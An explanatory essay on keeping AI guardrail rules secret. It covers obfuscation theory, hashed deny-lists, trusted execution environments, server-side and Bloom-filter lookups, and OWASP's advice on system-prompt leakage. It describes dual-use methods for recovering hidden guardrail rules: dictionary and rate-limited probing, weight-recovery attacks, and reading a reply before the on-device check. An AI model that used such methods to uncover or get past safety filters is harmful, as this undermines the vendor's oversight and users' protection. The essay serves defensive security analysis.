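Code obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard to follow. The vendor might use meaningless names, add pointless branches, or scatter the pieces of a key around the program. This hides the method from people with limited time, but it makes the software slower and harder for the vendor's own engineers to debug. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2013), a set of lecture slides, quotes Wikipedia's judgement that obfuscation makes reverse engineering "time-consuming, but not impossible". FairPlay seems to be a good example of obfuscation that is time-consuming to reverse engineer.

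Mathematicians have asked whether a stronger kind could exist, one that nobody could undo with any realistic amount of computing. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined the ideal as a "virtual black box". Anything that someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated program, they could also work out just by running it on inputs of their choice. In symbols, every efficient attacker A must have an efficient counterpart S such that

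`| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1] | ≤ a negligible amount`

Here O(P) is the obfuscated version of program P. The attacker A can examine O(P), while S knows only the size of P and the outputs P gives for inputs S chooses. A and S should be almost equally likely to answer "yes" to any yes-or-no question about P.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program reveal only its input-output behavior. Their proof uses two programs that share a secret password and a secret reply. The first returns the reply when given the password and zero otherwise. The second takes another program as input, runs it on the password, and outputs 1 if that program returns the secret reply.

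Someone with obfuscated copies of both programs can feed the first into the second and get the output 1. This works however thoroughly the code has been scrambled, because scrambling must not change what the first program does. Someone who can only send inputs has no program to feed in and would have to guess the password. Having the code therefore reveals something that black-box access doesn't. The full proof combines the two programs into one.

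The theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating a deny-list. Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it relies on running another program, which no deny-list needs to do. They left open whether obfuscation could work for some useful group of programs, but showed that, under widely believed assumptions, limiting it to simple circuits would not avoid the problem.

They also proposed weaker goals, one of which became known as indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which one the obfuscated version came from. For example, Apple could block "golliwog" and "golliwogg" with one pattern or with two separate rules. Indistinguishability obfuscation would hide which it had chosen, but not necessarily the blocked words.

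Even this weaker form of obfuscation is too slow for a phone. Schneier's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) welcomed a construction based on realistic assumptions but called it "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) still describes the technique as far from practical. PSE's *Machina iO*, a roadmap for making it practical, lists obfuscation of at least 64 bits as a focus for 2026. If that refers to input size, 64 bits is enough for eight letters.

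### Hiding a single term

In theory, a rule that matches one exact term is easier to keep secret. Computer scientists call such a rule a point function because it returns "yes" for one input and "no" for every other. The usual example is a login password check. The computer stores a scrambled version of the password, scrambles whatever the user types, and compares the two.

Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, showed how to hide a point function under a strong assumption. The construction needs a scrambling function that is easy to calculate but so hard to reverse that an attacker can do little better than guess. For a random input of n bits, an attacker of size s may succeed with probability at most

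`s^c ÷ 2^n`

where c is a constant. Wee didn't argue that this assumption was reasonable, but showed that a similar one was necessary.

With such a function, an attacker who sees the stored value can't do much better than a dictionary attack. That protects a random 128-bit password very well, since it has about 3 × 10^38 possibilities, but an attacker will find an English insult in at most a million guesses if it is in a million-word dictionary. A deny-list is useful only if people or models write the terms on it, so most of its entries have to be easy to guess.

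A vendor could hide the result of a replacement rule in a similar way. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* describes "digital lockers", which keep a message hidden until someone finds its key by exhaustive search. For Apple's rule that changes "golliwog" to "test complete", "golliwog" could be the key and "test complete" the hidden message. Someone reading the file would see neither, but trying "golliwog" would reveal both.

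### Making each guess slower

Services that store passwords often use a deliberately slow hash. A login requires only one calculation, so a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to the user, but an attacker faces that delay on every guess. A slow hash is much less suitable for an assistant's deny-list, because the device has to hash every word it checks.

If each hash takes 0.1 seconds on one processor core, an attacker can hash a million-word dictionary in about 28 hours. A phone checking a 200-word reply needs 20 seconds. If the list also contains phrases of two and three words, the phone has to hash another 397 word combinations from the reply, and the user waits about a minute in total.

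| Time per hash | Checking a 200-word reply | Trying a million words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 20 seconds | 28 hours |
| 0.01 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 0.001 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 0.0005 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 8 minutes |

The attacker has to compute 1,000,000 hashes, which is 5,000 times the 200 that a phone computes for one reply. A slower hash lengthens both tasks by the same factor. However, the attacker does the work only once, can split it among 100 cores to finish the slowest version in 17 minutes, and can publish the results for everyone else. A phone has to repeat its work for every reply.

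Adding a different salt to each entry would slow the phone down even more. Checking a 200-word reply against a list as long as GitHub Copilot's would take six and a half hours.

A phone could save time by checking common words in advance and storing whether each one is blocked. At 0.1 seconds per word, it could check 20,000 words in 33 minutes while charging overnight. But the stored results would include a readable list of the common words that Apple blocks. Storing only the allowed words would reveal the same list, since the blocked words would be the ones missing.

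A slow hash protects "granular mango serpent" rather well, since a search of three-word phrases would take thousands of years on one core. But that is one of Apple's test phrases, which are probably the entries it least needs to hide.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the device, so that even the owner isn't meant to read its contents. If the vendor keeps a guardrail there, the owner should have only black-box access, meaning they can test the guardrail but not read its rules. BlueFalconHD read the key to Apple's override files from ordinary software, so Apple evidently wasn't decrypting those files in such an area in 2025.

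A deny-list would easily fit in a device's protected areas, since 100,000 phrases averaging 20 characters each take up about 2 MB. A guardrail model is harder to run there because these areas typically have only about 128 MB of memory and can't use the graphics processor. At 2 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 75 MB for a model with 300 million parameters and 750 MB for one with 3 billion.

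Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, measured the slowdown on a desktop computer. GPT2-XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters, took 23.3 seconds per sample when it ran entirely inside Intel's trusted area. A design that sent most of the calculations to the graphics processor took 4.3 seconds. Xiong (2025), in *LoRO*, reports a much larger slowdown, 112 times, for fully shielded models. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, since the faster design in *Game of Arrows* already ran partly inside the trusted area.

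Engineers therefore tend to split the model between the trusted area and the graphics processor. The trusted area disguises the weights before passing them to the graphics processor, then corrects the results that come back. Most of the disguises Wang and colleagues reviewed shuffle the columns of numbers in the weights and multiply each column by a secret number.

An attacker can undo this scaling and moving of weight columns when the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Suppose a private column is (3, 4). The trusted area multiplies it by 0.5 and moves it, so the attacker sees (1.5, 2) in a different position. The matching column in the public model is (3.1, 3.9), because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. The cosine similarity between (1.5, 2) and (3.1, 3.9) is 0.9996, while an unrelated column such as (4, −3) scores 0. The attacker can match each disguised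 column with the public column closest to it in direction, then estimate the secret multiplier by comparing their lengths.

This matching restored more than 99% of the columns to their original positions. The attacker then briefly trained the recovered model, using less than 1% of the original amount of training data. On a 100-category image test, these copies scored between 87% and 90%, compared with 44% for a copy made with only black-box access and 93% for one made with no protection in place. Across all the tests, the disguises had almost no effect on what an attacker could achieve.

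The attack recovered weights that the designs had sent outside the trusted area. It didn't break into that area, and the team tested it on general models, not on guardrails, prompts or deny-lists. It also needs a parent model that the attacker can read. Apple's on-device language model isn't public as GPT-2 is, but every compatible phone has a copy. If Apple made a guardrail by fine-tuning that model and shielded only the guardrail, an attacker who could read the base model might use it as the parent.

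Wang and colleagues proposed a new disguise that also changes the direction of each column. It held the attack to 1.10 times the black-box result, compared with at least 1.64 times for the older disguises, and took 42% to 50% longer than the unprotected split. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found weaknesses in other schemes of this type, which save time by reusing a fixed set of secret values. Wang, Guan and colleagues, in *SLIM*, describe existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and offer their own as a solution. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, found a similar conflict between saving memory and running quickly when they tried to shield a whole language model on phones with TrustZone, the trusted area in Arm processors.

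A guardrail in a trusted area could keep its rules hidden and still be easy to bypass. If the main model runs outside that area and sends its replies in for checking, an owner with a debugger can read a reply before the check or ignore the verdict. To prevent this, the vendor would have to run the main model inside the trusted area too, or at least encrypt its output so that only the area could release it. The owner could also learn any replacement rule they triggered by comparing the text before and after the check.

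### Keeping the rules on a server

The device's owner can't open a file that stays on a server. For features that already run on Private Cloud Compute, such as summaries in Writing Tools, adding a server-side deny-list would change little for the user, because the text already goes to Apple's servers.

Using a server to check features that run on the device, such as proofreading, would mean losing the offline use and privacy that local processing offers. Each request would need one trip to the server to check the input and another to check the output. A delay of a tenth of a second per trip on a good connection would be tolerable, but on a train it could be several seconds. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that it can't read or keep users' text, which reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it.

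A server can also limit how fast people test the rules. Dittmar's team met a limit of about 1,000 requests a day for each token. At that rate, testing a 10,000-word vocabulary one word at a time would take about ten days with one token. With all the tokens the team collected, it would use less than one day's combined allowance.

Apple's privacy promises make other defences harder. A company that keeps no record of requests can't search past requests for signs that someone is testing dictionary words one by one. Apple has also promised to publish the software that runs on the servers processing these requests, so that researchers can check its privacy claims. Moving the deny-lists to a server would not keep them secret if the published software included them, but leaving them out would prevent researchers from checking part of what the servers do with a user's text.

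### Looking terms up privately

Apple's 2025 web-address filter suggests a compromise, in which the device consults a secret list without revealing what it is looking up. According to *First Look*, a blog post by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, the device first checks a web address against a compact summary of the list, called a Bloom filter. If there is no match, the page loads immediately. If there is a possible match, the device asks a server to confirm it. A relay hides the device's network location, and a form of encryption that allows calculation on encrypted data lets the server search its list without seeing the address.

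A Bloom filter is a row of bits, all initially off. To add an entry, the software hashes it in several ways and switches on the bit that each hash points to. To check a word, it looks at that word's bits. If any bit is off, the word is definitely not on the list. If all are on, the word may be on the list, or other entries may have switched on the same bits. The filter can therefore raise false alarms but never misses an entry, although Lawrence's post has this the wrong way round. For n entries, m bits and k hashes, the rate of false alarms is roughly

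`(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k`

An assistant could use the same method for blocked words, but a more accurate filter would reveal more. The table assumes that the reply has 200 different words, none of them blocked, and that the attacker tries a million words against the filter.

| Bits per entry | Hashes | Replies that need the server | False matches for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 81% | about 8,200 |
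| 20 | 14 | 1.3% | about 67 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.01% | fewer than 1 |

With 30 bits per entry, the phone almost never has to contact the server, but an attacker can use the filter alone to recover nearly every blocked word that appears in the dictionary. Reducing this to 10 bits mixes the real entries with thousands of false ones, but four in five replies then need a network connection. A web browser largely avoids this problem because it usually checks one address at a time rather than the 200 words of a reply.

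An attacker could also ask the server about all 8,200 doubtful words. Lawrence sees no way for the service to tell which device made a check. That protects users, but it also prevents the vendor from noticing when one device makes thousands of unusual lookups. Anonymous tokens with a daily limit might slow such a search.

Some of the filter's other limits would matter more for an assistant than for a browser. It can't work without the internet, and the device can't fetch a new Bloom filter more often than every 45 minutes. It also returns only a yes-or-no answer about a whole address and can't apply rules to parts of one. Apple's override files contain patterns and replacements, which a yes-or-no lookup couldn't handle without major changes.

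### Trained rules and frequent updates

Apple could also remove a rule from the deny-list and train the guardrail model to enforce it, which would leave no text to leak. Apple's engineers wouldn't be able to read the rule either, so they would need many tests to check what the model had learned. Training is slower than adding a line to a file, and the result is less predictable. For example, a model trained to avoid jokes about a politician might block text about a snooker player with the same surname.

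Training a rule into the model hides its wording better than its effects, because the device's owner can still test the model. Training adds the most secrecy for a rule that fits in a few revealing words, such as a politician's name, and the least for a general rule that everybody expects, such as a ban on bomb-making instructions.

Vendors can also change their rules often so that a leaked copy goes out of date. Apple's Core ML talk describes sending new models to devices without updating the app. Each device schedules its own download, so old and new rules would be in use at the same time. The same system can send different models to different groups of devices. A vendor could use it to vary the rules between phones, so that an attack that worked on the attacker's phone might fail on the victim's. But customers would also see the same sentence allowed on one phone and blocked on another.

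Updating the rules helps most when recovering them takes longer than the time between versions, which is rarely true for long. Finding a key the first time may take weeks of skilled work, but a program can then repeat this in minutes unless the vendor also changes the protection. The researchers who decrypted TOM-Skype's lists collected new versions every day.

Changing the salt on a hashed list has a similar weakness. An attacker who already knows 1,000 of the entries can hash them with the new salt and immediately see which are still on the list. Only the new entries require a full search. Updating a system prompt may help even less, since Xie's team found that related or outdated prompts were about as useful to an attacker as the exact ones.

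### Treating prompts as public

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, to keep passwords and access keys out of it, and to enforce permissions in ordinary software outside the model. For example, if an assistant must not send money without approval, the payment software should require that approval regardless of the prompt.

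This is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to prompts, and it works well for permissions. A payment system can refuse an unapproved transfer even if the attacker has read all of its code. The principle is harder to follow for rules about language, because no filter reliably recognises every harmful sentence. A vendor therefore can't yet publish its rules and rely on the rest of the design to withstand any attack. Nasr's team got past most of the published defences it tested.

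The best reply to OWASP is that a secret doesn't have to last forever to be useful. *MirageNet* (2026) argues this for model weights: hiding them forces a thief to copy the model through queries, which takes more resources and is more complex. For prompts, the best example is Xie's simulated attack on the Trae coding agent, which rarely worked without the leaked text. An attacker who would need a week to mount an attack without a leaked file may give up.

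Apple's encryption appears to have delayed the disclosure of its override files. The decrypted files were published about eight months after Apple Intelligence reached the public in October 2024, though nobody knows whether others had recovered them privately before then. There is no evidence that the delay prevented a jailbreak. Apple took about five months to release a fix after RSAC reported its injection attack, so a secret that lasts only a few days or weeks may be exposed long before the vendor fixes the underlying fault.

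OWASP's advice and this reply are compatible in practice, because a vendor can encrypt its files to slow people down while designing the product as if everyone had read them. It would be a mistake to accept a weaker guardrail because the file is encrypted, or to put anything in the file that would do serious damage if it leaked. A leaked list of insults would be embarrassing, but an attacker could immediately use a working access key.

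### What testing would still reveal

A perfect virtual black box, as Barak defines it, hides everything about a program except what someone could learn by testing it. The device's owner could still run the guardrail and find blocked words by trying them. If the owner can call the deny-list directly, as Pastuszak did with an encrypted model, they don't have to wait for the main model to write a reply. At a thousandth of a second per check, testing a million words would take about 17 minutes.

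Wee proved a more general version of this point. The strongest guarantee of concealment covers every kind of attacker, including one who wants a working copy of the rule and not just the answer to a yes-or-no question. This guarantee is possible only for rules that can be learned by testing alone. An attacker who has the obfuscated program already has a working copy, so the guarantee holds only if someone who can only send inputs could produce an equally good one.

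Point functions don't meet that condition, because finding a random password by trial and error takes far too long. Wee's construction protects them in the weaker, yes-or-no sense. On a deny-list, this protection could hide only the terms that nobody is likely to try.
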